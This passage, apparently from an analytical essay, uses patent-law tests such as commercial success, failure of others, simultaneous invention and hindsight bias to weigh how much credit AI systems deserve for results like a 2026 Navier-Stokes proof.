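MRI asserted, without analysis, that Samsung's products were coextensive with its patent claims. Buyers of an outdoor display presumably care about the picture, and MRI did not show that screen quality was insignificant to sales. For direct proof of a nexus, MRI relied heavily on Samsung's dismantling of the rival display. This argument also failed, because the board accepted testimony that Samsung had already completed its design, and much of MRI's other evidence depended on the argument. The judges did not discuss the licences separately, although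 *Ancora* had eased the nexus requirement for licences nine months earlier.

The rejection of the evidence of failed attempts is the most interesting, since courts usually respect this kind of evidence. Samsung may have struggled with outdoor displays for many reasons, and its struggles would support MRI's patent only if they came from lacking the narrow air channel.

### Merges on commercial success

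Robert Merges, who ranked the failure of others so highly in his 1988 article, was much more critical of commercial success. Building on a 1966 article by Edmund Kitch, he treated the argument from sales as a chain of inferences:

1. The product sold because of the invention.
2. People in the trade could see beforehand that such a product would sell.
3. Competitors therefore tried to develop it.
4. They failed because the solution was not obvious.

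Each inference can be wrong. Advertising, a trusted brand or a dominant firm's control over its distributors can sell an ordinary product. The demand may have surprised everyone, including the inventor. Competitors may have seen the opportunity but lacked money or been busy with other work. Those who did try may only have been slower, since someone has to be first to reach even an obvious solution. If each inference has an independent 80% chance of being right, all four are right only 41% of the time.

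The nexus requirement covers only the first inference, that the product sold because of the claimed feature. A company can prove that customers bought its chainring for the teeth without showing whether anyone else had tried to make such teeth.

Praise and copying require similar chains of inference. A court that infers difficulty from praise has to assume that the speaker admired the claimed feature, and admired it for being hard to achieve. But people also praise things for being useful, elegant or made by a business partner. With copying, the court has to assume that the competitor copied because it could not find its own solution. Copying is often cheaper than designing, though, and customers may want products that work the same way. Two products can also look alike when nobody copied, as the board found in Samsung's case.

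### From the result to the AI system

Patent law requires a link between the evidence and the invention, and crediting an AI system requires a second link between the invention and the system. For example, decades of failed attempts to prove a conjecture can show that its proof is an advance, but there must also be evidence that the system supplied the part nobody else had been able to work out.

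Causes other than the AI may also explain a result's success, as advertising may explain a product's sales. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, based on a public lecture, Tao (2026) complains that companies and researchers announce successes but not failures, and that they often don't disclose four facts: the number of attempts, the amount of human scaffolding, the computing used, and how much earlier literature contaminated the problem. Human scaffolding is everything people supply around the system's work, such as choosing the problem, writing prompts and checking answers. Publicity belongs on this list too, because it affects the praise a result attracts.

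| Competing cause | What it might explain | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Many attempts | One lucky success among failures nobody reported | A full list of the problems tried |
| Human scaffolding | The choice of problem, the direction or a decisive hint | All the prompts, with dates and authors |
| Computing | A success that an older model would have reached on the same budget | The cost, and a run of the older model |
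| Contamination | An idea that came from an earlier author | Problems with no published solution |
| Publicity | Admiration for a famous problem or company | Specialists' opinions of the particular new step |

These causes take credit away from the model in different ways. If a success is due to scaffolding or contamination, the credit belongs to other people. If it is due to a large amount of computing, the credit stays with the AI system, but the computing changes what the success shows about the system's ability, just as the number of alloys tested affects how surprising the best one is.

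A well-designed test removes several of these causes beforehand. FrontierMath Erdős did so by choosing its problems and setting the number of attempts before the models ran. Tao describes another such test, the First Proof project, in which mathematicians contribute research problems that they have solved but whose solutions they have never posted online. In the second batch, four AI systems tried ten problems, and expert referees passed at least one solution to seven of them. Each problem took tens to hundreds of dollars of computing. Contamination is unlikely in this design, and the cost is public. However, a solver knows that each problem has a solution within reach of a working mathematician, a hint that nobody has for an open problem. *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026), an essay opposing any use of AI in mathematics, objects that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google funded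 the project and that their donations went to research grants for its referees. This is a reason for caution about the grades, but not about where the solutions came from.

### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians have also tried to change what authors disclose. The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics came out of a 2025 workshop in the Netherlands. Its organisers published it in June 2026, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. It has 23 recommendations, and Tao quotes four that are addressed to individual mathematicians:

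- Disclose the use of automated tools, in a section of the paper on tools and computational resources.
- Help reviewers by disclosing tools, giving precise references to earlier results, and supplying formal proofs where that is feasible.
- Keep credit and responsibility with people, and do not assign them to automated systems.
- Make an active effort to find and credit the sources that made a result possible, and say so explicitly if satisfactory attribution is impossible.

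The attribution rule is the most useful for establishing a nexus because it makes the human author responsible for tracing the ideas that a language model reproduces. The disclosure rule covers computing and some of the scaffolding. None of the four rules requires authors to report the number of failed attempts, although Tao separately wants new places to publish negative and partial results.

The authorship rule covers who may receive credit, not who did what. Under it, a mathematician who typed one sentence into a chatbot and one who worked with it for a year could both sign as sole author. Tao's rule of thumb is stricter, and says that authors should not publish a result if they could not give a clear, expert-level and properly attributed talk on it. Weinreich calls the declaration an opt-in statement that leaves its signatories generous room for interpretation. A company announcing a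 result on its own website can also ignore the declaration.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026 a result arrived that tested all of this. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid that nobody can compress, they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*,  with ∇ · *u* = 0,

where *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* the pressure, *ν* the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and *f* any outside force, such as a propeller. Setting *ν* to zero gives the simpler Euler equations. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, with a prize of $1 million. Its official version lists four statements, A to D, and a proof of any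 of them counts as a solution. A and B state that flows without an outside force always stay smooth. C and D state that some flow with a smooth outside force breaks down.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced a proof of statements C and D, together with a version in Lean. In the construction, a vortex spirals inward, growing longer and thinner, while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents had found the construction 88 hours after the first agents started. A second model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote the Lean version in another 17 hours.

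Twelve hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced related results with Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July. With help from several AI models, including OpenAI's Codex, they had proved that the Euler equations can develop a singularity under a smooth outside force. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had learned of their research direction and raced ahead on it.

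| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Luis Martínez-Zoroa introduces his method in a doctoral dissertation under Diego Córdoba in Madrid |
| 2023 | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa have shown that a version of the Euler equations breaks down under a messy, irregular force |
| 22 August 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge have a Lean-checked proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
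| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that two Millennium problems have fallen, and launches its agents |
| 5 September | The agents reach the Navier–Stokes proof |
| 7–8 September | Buckmaster announces just before midnight, and OpenAI follows the next day |

### Is the result an advance?

The evidence on this question is strong. The problem had a precise statement and a prize long before anyone solved it, and Lean confirms the proof. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the Clay Institute's official description, told Quanta Magazine he was thrilled that the problem was solved.

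The nexus here has one weakness of the kind that defeated SRAM. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, points out that the proof does not settle the better-known question of whether flows without an outside force always stay smooth. OpenAI's proof is coextensive with the official problem, because Fefferman's description allows a force. But it covers only part of what people have meant by the Navier–Stokes problem since Jean Leray's work in 1934, and some of the problem's fame comes from the part that remains unsolved. This makes the result a little less important but no less new.

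Evidence of surprise is weaker than it looks. Córdoba said that ten years ago nobody believed in a singularity for Navier–Stokes. But Thomas Hou and Guo Luo had found one for the Euler equations in 2013, for a fluid spinning inside a cylinder. Because of later results, specialists thought by about 2019 that Navier–Stokes might have one too. A survey of specialists in August 2026 would probably have found many who expected the answer that OpenAI's agents proved.

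### Is the advance the AI's?

Fefferman said the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Most researchers had been looking for singularities by computer simulation, then proving bounds on every numerical error. Martínez-Zoroa's method needs no computer. It combines an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a new solution that breaks down. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force could be too irregular to meet the Clay Institute's conditions. According to Quanta Magazine, both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on this work, and the remaining task was to build a similar series whose combined force stays smooth.

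The problem's age therefore counts for less in the AI system's favour. Comparing the agents' 88 hours with ninety years of failure is misleading, because the layering method did not exist for most of that time. The step that the agents took had been available to others for about three years, and few people were working in that style. Quanta Magazine describes Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba as oddballs in their field. The best evidence that the step was hard is that these two, who understood the method better than anyone, had not completed it.

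A result can be new even if it builds on other people's ideas. The agents' contribution was to control the force in the presence of viscosity, which was enough to finish a Millennium problem. The main text of OpenAI's announcement names Leray, Buckmaster and Alpöge but not Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa, who should have been named first under the Leiden rule on attribution.

OpenAI's staff also steered the work. They gave the four official statements to separate groups of agents, along with some easier problems. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had shown that the Euler equations can break down without any outside force. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler proof, and replaced the model with a further-trained version once one was available. They used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to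 the others, and the group that succeeded had received such guidance. OpenAI stresses that these prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results. So the mathematical content may well have come from the agents, while people decided where to look and when to concentrate the effort. Mathematicians normally give a research director some credit for similar decisions.

The rumour was also a form of scaffolding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and was curious whether its own could (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*). The rumour was wrong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved a Millennium problem, but it still suggested that current models could solve one. Buckmaster suspects that it also conveyed the idea of using an outside force. OpenAI's account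 offers an innocent explanation, because anyone who assigns all four official statements will have some agents working on C and D. It does not give the daily number of agents on each statement. A sharp shift towards C and D before any agent had made progress on them would support Buckmaster's suspicion, and an even split would count against it.

### Private drafts

Buckmaster and Alpöge had used Codex during their project, and Buckmaster raised the possibility that their private material had contributed. OpenAI replied that no researcher or agent had seen their work before its release, but that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Awan reports a later update in which the company said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training.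 That period includes the Lean-checked Euler proof but not the whole project, which had lasted most of a year, though Buckmaster describes the earlier progress as slow.

Accounts conflict on how similar the proofs are. Altman wrote that the approaches "appear to be different". Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Euler proof used totally different means from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, according to Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, but that its Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to theirs. A similar method is poor evidence of a leak here, because both teams could read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, and OpenAI's agents had a stored copy of the internet. As in the enzyme dispute, a shared detail with no public source would be better evidence. An outside examiner with access to the private drafts and the 2.7 million messages the agents sent while working on Navier–Stokes could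 search them for such a detail.

The Euler result gives OpenAI's model a better claim. Its agents proved the unforced version, which is harder than the version with a smooth force because zero is also a smooth force. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used the layering method in a way that needed a force, and Buckmaster and Alpöge had not announced the unforced result. OpenAI concedes priority to them on the forced Euler equations and claims it on Navier–Stokes.

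### Money, attempts and authorship

OpenAI disclosed more about its computing than you would expect from Tao's complaint. Its executives said solving the problem cost millions of dollars. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) across all the problems, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, that would be 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work. The company also disclosed that it had tried all six Millennium problems then open. Navier–Stokes was its one success in six attempts, although it cut the other five short to concentrate on that problem.

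It was less open about who did what. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics (2026)*, an essay signed "A worried Belgian researcher", notes that the only author on the manuscript's title page is "OPENAI". Readers cannot tell where the strategy came from, or which work was done by the company's mathematicians and which by the agents. Corporate authorship also departs from the Leiden rule, since it credits neither a person nor a machine. Authorship became part of the quarrel too. According to Mills, Buckmaster alleged that Bubeck had pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. OpenAI says it offered a simultaneous release and a joint announcement recognising the pair's priority.

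The public reaction is hardly evidence for or against the proof. Weinreich reports that a statement by Fields Medallists, describing a "severe misalignment" between AI companies and mathematicians, had gathered 8,000 signatures by late September. The signatories were objecting to how companies behave, and many admirers were responding to the problem's fame and the short time taken. A specialist's opinion of how the agents kept the force smooth would be better evidence than either reaction.

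OpenAI could test how much the model contributed by experiment. It could give the new model only the official problem statement, with no Euler proof and no pooled insights, and give an older model everything the successful group received. If the new model succeeded alone and the older one failed with help, most of the credit would belong to the new model. Nobody is likely to do this for Navier–Stokes, at several million dollars a run. The Euler problem would be a cheaper place to start, since it took about 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1% of the Navier–Stokes total, but the models would need to have no access to the proofs now public.

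## Simultaneous invention and the researcher who has AI

Buckmaster and Alpöge announced their work on fluid equations twelve hours before OpenAI announced its own, and the two sides then quarrelled about priority and leaks. Under patent law, the coincidence could count against both sides. Simultaneous invention is the one common secondary consideration that normally hurts the inventor, because it suggests that ordinary skill was enough to produce the invention. Patently-O (2008) notes that the Federal Circuit had applied it much less often than the others.

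### Clean water and cardboard

*Ecolochem v. Southern California Edison* (2000) concerned a way of removing oxygen from the water in nuclear power plants. An older article by Houghton had described using the chemical hydrazine with carbon as a catalyst, but the carbon left impurities in the water. Ecolochem added a resin bed to remove them. Before Ecolochem's patent issued, Todd Hook, an engineer at another firm, had combined the same two steps. Ecolochem argued that the idea came from Hook's supervisor, an acknowledged expert, and that what is obvious to an expert proves nothing about ordinary practitioners. Witnesses testified that Hook had worked largely on his own, and the Federal Circuit accepted the trial judge's finding of simultaneous invention.

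Most of the patent survived anyway, because the industry distrusted the hydrazine method and nobody had shown why a skilled person would have chosen it as a starting point. Only claim 20 fell, because Ecolochem had conceded that it looked obvious and its other evidence was too weak to overcome the concession. The judges, quoting a 1969 case, called near-simultaneous invention "strong evidence of what constitutes the level of ordinary skill", though not decisive.

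The evidence weighed more in the Federal Circuit's *Geo. M. Martin Co. v. Alliance Machine Systems International LLC* (2010). The patent covered a machine that snaps stacks of cardboard sheets into bundles along scored lines. When stacks of different heights went through side by side, rigid clamps crushed the tall ones and let the short ones slip. Martin's clamps pressed down through a fluid-filled cushion, which spread the force evenly. A rival machine, the Tecasa, had every feature in the disputed claims. People in the United States knew of it by June 2002, about a year after the earliest date Martin claimed for a working version of its own machine. The trial judge assumed that Martin was first, so the Tecasa was not prior art, but he still counted it as a simultaneous invention.

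Martin argued that a year was too long. The appeals court replied that this argument would have been stronger if the Tecasa had been the only example of simultaneous invention. But one company had sold clamps with air bags in 1996, and another had put an air bag beneath the stacks in 1998. The trial judge wrote that nearly everyone who met the problem "came up with the same general hydraulic design". The appeals court still said that simultaneous invention suggests obviousness only "in some rare instances". According to Foley & Lardner, it applied the same rule in a later case on DNA sequencing.

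In the dispute over patents on CRISPR gene editing, the near-simultaneous success of six research groups did not prove that the invention was obvious. Researchers at the University of California had described how CRISPR-Cas9 cuts DNA, but had not yet shown it working in eukaryotic cells, the kind with a nucleus that make up plants and animals. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts held patents on that use. California argued that the six groups' success made the Broad's step obvious, but the Federal Circuit ruled that the two sides' claims could coexist, according to Justia's *University of California v. Broad Institute, Inc.* (2018). Venable (2018) reports that the judges accepted the patent board's view that the six successes did not show a reasonable expectation of success beforehand, since other systems had failed in such cells. California's own inventors had also expressed doubts at the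 time.

MBHB's *Federal Circuit Affirms PTAB Decision in CRISPR Case* gives another reason for the ruling. The case was an interference, the old American procedure for deciding which of two rivals invented something first. The rivals in an interference have nearly always made the invention at about the same time, so if near-simultaneous invention were enough to make it obvious, winning would be pointless.

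### How common multiple discovery is

In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 such cases, 179 with two discoverers and 51 with three. Merton thought many apparently solitary discoveries would have been made by others too, but scientists usually abandon their own version when they see the result in print.

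The legal scholar Mark Lemley made a similar case about technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012). Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on the telephone on the same day in 1876, and Thomas Edison was one of several people working on the light bulb. Lemley concluded that two or more teams had independently reached most famous inventions at nearly the same time, which is a problem for a legal system built around the lone inventor.

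So simultaneity is a puzzling kind of evidence. If it shows that an invention was obvious, most of the great inventions were obvious. The answer depends mainly on how many people were trying. Compare a routine result, which half of the competent teams would reach in a given period, with a hard one that only one team in 500 would reach. If the teams work independently, the chance that at least two succeed is

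1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of teams and *p* is each team's chance of success.

| Teams working on the problem | Chance of at least two successes, routine result | Chance of at least two successes, hard result | Weight in favour of "routine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 0.02% | about 5,600 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 1.7% | about 57 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 59% | 1.7 |

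If each of a thousand teams has a 1-in-500 chance of making a discovery, more than one will usually make it. Famous problems attract many teams, so the multiple discoveries in Merton's and Lemley's lists may still have been very hard to make.

The share of teams that succeed is more informative than the fact that two did. Very few companies made cardboard bundle breakers, and most of those that met the problem solved it in much the same way. CRISPR drew laboratories from all over the world, and six successes may have been a small fraction of the attempts. If only two teams in a crowded field succeeded, that would suggest the result was hard, because hundreds should have reached a routine one. But as Merton pointed out, the first publication stops the other teams, so a low count may not mean the result was hard.

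People may also reach the same invention at about the same time because something has just changed. Ecolochem applied for its patent in December 1983, the year after an industry body issued guidelines recommending oxygen-free water, so the demand was new. In the CRISPR case, the basic system was new. Simultaneous success soon after such a change shows that the change made the last step possible for several teams. It is little evidence of how hard that step was for the best of them, and no evidence about the work that produced the change.

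### AI systems that arrive together

AI is a change of this kind in nearly every field at once. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved the same five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Few companies had systems of that standard, so two successes suggest that the five problems were within reach of any leading laboratory's best model that month. The results are weaker evidence about problems that nobody has solved, because contestants know that every Olympiad problem has a fairly short solution.

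The clearest research case is the Euler equations. Buckmaster and Alpöge's result and OpenAI's came within days of each other after decades without a proof, though only the first needs an outside force. The timing fits the arrival of capable models much better than a sudden improvement in mathematicians. It also fits the 2023 work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which gave everyone a method to extend. The enzyme with CRISPR-like repeats may be another case, if Mestre's team in Copenhagen and Anthropic's agents found it independently.

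None of these parties was as independent as the teams in the formula. The rumour that prompted OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort gave it encouragement that an isolated inventor lacks. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text by similar methods, so they tend to succeed and fail on the same problems. Running ten thousand copies of one model is closer to giving one team much more time than to adding ten thousand independent teams.

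The shared literature matters less for the legal question, because patent law assumes that every skilled person knows the same prior art. If two models reach a result from the same public papers, that is good evidence that a model of that quality could derive it from those papers, but not that a person of ordinary skill could.

A laboratory can estimate *p* directly by running a stored AI model a hundred times on the same problem and counting the successes, without waiting for two parties to happen to reach the same result at about the same time. Human researchers can't be tested this way, because a chemist who has learned the answer can't try the problem again without knowing it.

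### Abbott's inventive machine

The legal scholar Ryan Abbott's *Everything Is Obvious*, written before language models could do research, proposes adding a sixth factor to the five that American courts use to judge ordinary skill. The new factor is the technology that workers in the field use. A chemist with a computer that can search every known catalyst finds more things obvious than a chemist with a shelf of journals.

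More radically, Abbott thinks that once researchers in a field routinely ask an inventive machine, the machine should replace the skilled person as the yardstick. A court would establish how widely researchers use such machines, choose one or more to represent the field, and ask whether the invention would have been obvious to them. Abbott doubts that judges could imagine the answer, so he suggests testing whether the machine can reproduce the invention. It might get all the public prior art and one day to work. He notes that a time limit is essential, because a program that produces half-random output would eventually hit on almost anything.

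If several machines are in common use, Abbott prefers to call an invention obvious only when all of them would find it so. This would still reward a company whose machine outperforms the rest. An inventor could also rely on an unusual insight or on data that nobody else has. But the standard would rise as the machines improved, and Abbott thinks everything will eventually be obvious to a commonly used computer, hence his title. At that point, nobody should get a patent under the present rules.

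Courts have already accepted a milder version of the idea. In *In re Kubin* (2009), the Federal Circuit found it obvious to isolate the gene for a known protein, because reliable laboratory methods had made a once unpredictable task predictable. In *AliveCor v. Apple* (2025), a case about wearable devices that detect irregular heartbeats, the court agreed that a skilled person could apply machine learning in ways the earlier documents had not specifically described.

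Gurgula, in *AI-assisted inventions in the field of drug discovery*, argues that the definition of the skilled person should include an AI tool, and warns that otherwise companies will get patents on what their software routinely produces. She wants courts to assess the person's inventive work, not the tool's computing power.

### Ni's objections

Ni (2026), in *The Struggling Hypothetical*, agrees that the ordinary drug researcher now has AI, but doubts that a court can work out how good that researcher is. A drug company's results depend on confidential data and model settings, which are not prior art, so the hypothetical researcher has only the public versions. A molecule may therefore look surprising in court even though the company's own chemists, with better private tools, found it routine. Conversely, a court that assumes the researcher can use any published algorithm skilfully may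 reject inventions that few real chemists could have made.

He sees similar problems with Abbott's reproduction test. The test's result depends on the training data and on how many attempts the court allows, and the same model can give different answers to the same question.

Drug companies have opposed putting AI into the standard. Ni cites a letter in which the biotechnology company Amgen told the Patent Office that a person with AI has extraordinary skill, not ordinary skill. The industry's main American association called the use of AI in drug discovery recent and highly experimental. Ni replies that American courts have treated slow and expensive techniques as routine when people in the field knew them. That seems right, but cost still matters in deciding what is ordinary. A method that costs a few dollars spreads through a field in months, but almost no mathematics department can afford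 a run like OpenAI's on Navier–Stokes, which cost millions.

### Can secondary considerations rescue the test?

In a 2020 article in the law journal *IIC*, Daniele Fabris proposed that judges rely more on secondary considerations as AI makes the skilled person harder to imagine, which he thought they could do without new legislation. According to Ni, Fabris expects long-felt need to be especially useful for medicines, because juries readily see the need for a treatment and nobody has to explain how the AI model found the treatment.

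Ni rejects this because more powerful tools strengthen the basic case for obviousness, so the same circumstantial evidence is less likely to outweigh it. The tools also weaken the evidence itself. He cites Lemley's suggestion that simultaneous invention can defeat evidence of long-felt need when a shock such as AI lets everyone do what they long could not. He also discusses Patric Reinbold, who expects courts to ask about failed competitors who had the same AI as the inventor.

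Ni's objection is convincing for old records and less so for new ones. Forty years of failure before 2025 show only that a problem was hard for people without these models. But people with AI also fail, and their failures are easier to date and count. If GPT-6 Astra repeatedly failed to prove a conjecture in FrontierMath Erdős, there is a documented failure by a well-equipped solver. If somebody proves that conjecture next year with an unaided idea, the model's failure will be stronger evidence than most of the human ones, so long as that person did not simply have a newer model.

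Ni proposes eventually replacing nonobviousness for new drugs with a test of "inventive commercial viability". The Food and Drug Administration would assess a compound's technical merits, and the Patent Office would still decide whether to grant the patent. He worries that a molecule can be easy to find but enormously expensive to test in patients. If it is too obvious to patent, companies may abandon it before the trials, even though it could save lives.

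### The Patent Office's position

In 2024 the Patent Office asked the public how the spread of AI affects prior art and the level of ordinary skill, which prompted the letters from Amgen and others. Kathi Vidal, then its director, wrote that May that the Office would not generally require applicants to disclose their use of AI. Abbott's scheme depends on such a requirement, because examiners would need the disclosures to learn when machines had become standard in a field.

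In November 2025 the Office replaced its guidance on inventorship. The new guidance treats AI systems as tools, comparable to laboratory equipment, and makes inventorship depend on whether a human conceived the invention. It doesn't address how skilled an ordinary researcher is when using AI. By the end of 2025 the Office had adopted no separate standard of ordinary skill for fields that use AI, so examiners still applied the five general factors case by case. Those factors can account for AI, as *AliveCor* shows, but they give examiners no way to measure what it adds.

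### One proof at two dates

Suppose a conjecture has been open for decades. In one history, a mathematician proves it in 2024 after three years of work. In another, nobody proves it until 2026, when a student gives the statement to a public model, which writes a proof for $50. The two proofs match line by line, and Lean accepts both. Are they the same advance?

The two proofs are equally valuable as mathematics, because the theorem has the same consequences in both histories and a reader learns the same thing from the argument. The first history is slightly better for everyone because the theorem arrives two years sooner. The value of a result is separate from the effort of finding it, so the 2026 proof isn't worthless just because it was easy to find.

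The two finders deserve different credit. The mathematician did something exceptional, because an ordinary specialist in 2024 could not have produced the proof. By 2026 an ordinary specialist could have got it for $50, so the student did not overcome a difficulty that had stopped everybody else. The student deserves credit for choosing the question and perhaps for understanding the answer. The model's developers deserve credit for removing the difficulty, though they did so for thousands of problems at once and not especially for this one.

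In his work on human genius, Merton counted at least 32 discoveries that the Victorian physicist Lord Kelvin made and later learned others had made too. Other scientists could have made each of them, but it took about thirty people to match what Kelvin did alone. A general AI system may earn its reputation in the same way, by reaching many results that some specialist could also have reached.

The $50 price needs checking before anyone calls the 2026 proof routine. If only one run in twenty succeeds, the expected cost is $1,000, and someone must identify the successful run, which is easy with Lean. If the student tried the model on 500 conjectures and it solved only this one, the total cost was $25,000. Contamination is not a concern here because nobody had proved the conjecture before.

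The thought experiment works only because each proof is judged against the tools of its own year. Patent law fixes a date for the same reason. Without a fixed date, the mathematician's 2024 achievement would count for less in 2026 and might count for nothing by 2030, though the work had not changed. Ignoring the date can also make an AI system look better than it is, as when a company compares it with everyone who ever failed instead of with researchers who had the best public model of the previous month.

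The natural date for judging a scientific result is the day somebody obtained it, if there is a reliable record, and otherwise the day it became public. The ordinary researcher should be assumed to have the papers and public models available on that day, but not a company's internal system. A result obtained with an internal model in May can therefore be exceptional, even if obtaining it in October would be routine because the company by then sells access to a model as good.

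A referee judging what a researcher could have done at a past date needs the AI models from that date as well as the papers. Ni mentions a proposal by Raina Haque, Simone Rose and Nick DeSetto that the Patent Office keep an archive of AI models, indexed by month or even by day, for examiners to query. The archive would be expensive and would leave out private models, but examiners could test a model instead of imagining a practitioner.

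Courts would also need to define "at about the same time" much more narrowly. A year's gap was acceptable in the cardboard case because bundle breakers changed slowly. Two AI results a year apart may come from systems so different that the second success is no evidence that the first was easy.

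## How well secondary considerations have worked in patent cases

Judges admit evidence of long-felt need, failure by others and unexpected results largely to counter hindsight bias. Experiments support their concern about hindsight fairly well, but offer little support for the idea that such evidence corrects it.

### Mock jurors and two patents

Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, used two patents from real lawsuits. One covered a baseball marked with finger positions, which let players learn different pitches without a coach. The other covered a plastic fishing lure with salt mixed into the plastic. Mock jurors read roughly a page on the prior art and the problem. Some then said whether a solution would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill. Others first read what the inventor had done, then answered the same question.

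| Invention | Called it obvious without knowing the solution | Called it obvious after reading the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Marked baseball | 24% | 76% |
| Salty lure | 23% | 59% |

If each share is treated as a probability, learning the answer multiplied the odds of "obvious" by about 10 for the baseball and about 5 for the lure. Circumstantial evidence would need a similar weight to cancel that effect. The evidence from ALZA's failed muscle relaxant had an estimated weight of only about 3.

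Mandel also tried to correct hindsight bias. Instructions that described the bias and warned jurors against it did not help, and evidence of secondary considerations did not cure it. 271 Patent Blog's *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006), which summarises the work, adds that educating jurors and giving them incentives to avoid hindsight also failed. In studies of commercial litigation, jurors had resisted hindsight better when the defence lawyer accused the other side of wanting them to be "Monday morning quarterbacks", but this did not work for patents. In his follow-up, *Patently Non-Obvious II*, Mandel found that the *Graham* framework did not solve the problem. He also could not show that the Federal Circuit's demand for a specific reason to combine known elements, which *KSR* later loosened, reduced hindsight.

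The only method that substantially reduced the effect was making people start from the prior art and the problem instead of the invention. Mandel therefore proposed splitting jury trials. Jurors would first hear about the prior art and the problem, without learning what the inventor did, and decide whether any solution was obvious. If they said no, the patent would survive. If they said yes, they would learn about the invention, write down reasons someone might not have reached it, and then judge whether it was obvious. A judge sitting alone could not do this, because the judge has to know the invention to run the trial.

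Such a trial would suit only some secondary considerations. Lawyers could describe failed attempts and a long-felt need without revealing the answer, but they couldn't describe praise, copying or sales figures without revealing it.

### Whether hindsight is a mistake

Lunney and Johnson argue in *Not So Obvious After All* (2012) that courts worry too much about hindsight bias. They point out that Mandel asked one group whether "a" solution was obvious and the other whether "this" solution was, which are different questions. His jurors also had very little information, so the solution may have been the only part they understood. In a real trial, both sides spend days explaining the earlier technology.

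The researchers ran their own test on students, using the problem of designing a cheap toothbrush that cleans between the teeth as well as floss does and behind them as well as an ultrasonic brush does.

| What the students had | Called the solution obvious |
|---|---|
| The prior art and the problem | 48% |
| The same, plus the actual solution | 70% |
| Four possible solutions, with the news that one had worked | 38% |
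| The same four, after writing down their own idea | 58% |

Lunney and Johnson consider the 58% the best estimate, because those students had worked on the problem a little, as a practitioner would. That figure is statistically indistinguishable from the 70% with full hindsight. They suggest that people without technical training overestimate how hard a problem is, and that knowing the answer may correct that error.

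The data are too weak to support that conclusion. With about fifty students in a group, 58% is not clearly different from the 48% among students who had no hindsight. The order of the list also mattered a lot. Among students who had written nothing down, 90% called the solution at the top of the list obvious, and only 6% said the same of the one at the bottom. Among those who had written down an idea, 48% called the bottom one obvious. Differences this large suggest that many students were guessing.

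Lunney and Johnson also point out that courts are inconsistent about hindsight. Sales, licences and copying all happen after the invention, yet the Federal Circuit says such evidence may be the "most probative and cogent" in the record. Lunney and Johnson prefer an older way to guard against hindsight, which is to ask why nobody else thought of something so easy. In an 1897 case, a change to sewing machine bearings looked trivial, but mechanics at several manufacturers had missed it for twenty years. Once it was invented, the plaintiff used it in more than nine million machines.

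So they trust a kind of courtroom evidence that did not help Mandel's mock jurors. Both could be right, since a short written summary may be less persuasive than a witness describing twenty years of failure.

### What courts do with the evidence

Lee Petherbridge and Polk Wagner found in 2007 that the Federal Circuit had held patents obvious in 58% of its decisions on the question since 1990. The Supreme Court decided *KSR* the same year. Jason Rantanen's *The Federal Circuit's New Obviousness Jurisprudence* recounts that Rebecca Eisenberg expected the Federal Circuit to change its language but not its results, while Harold Wegner expected it to start finding more inventions obvious immediately. The study's findings mostly matched Wegner's prediction.

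Holte and Sichelman (2019), in *Cycles of Obviousness*, provide the most detailed record. They and about fifteen assistants coded the reasoning in 319 district court and 192 Federal Circuit decisions from 2003 to 2013, including which secondary considerations were part of it. They left out jury verdicts in the district courts. After *KSR*, the share of decisions finding only obviousness rose from 27% to 46% in the district courts and by about eight percentage points at the Federal Circuit.

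| Evidence in the court's reasoning | District courts before *KSR* | District courts after | Federal Circuit before | Federal Circuit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial success | 38% | 41% | 27% | 29% |
| Long-felt need | 33% | 32% | 15% | 20% |
| Unexpected results or scepticism | 19% | 34% | 24% | 28% |
| Failure of others | 13% | 18% | 18% | 8% |
| Copying | 16% | 15% | 9% | 13% |
| Praise | 7% | 11% | 3% | 9% |

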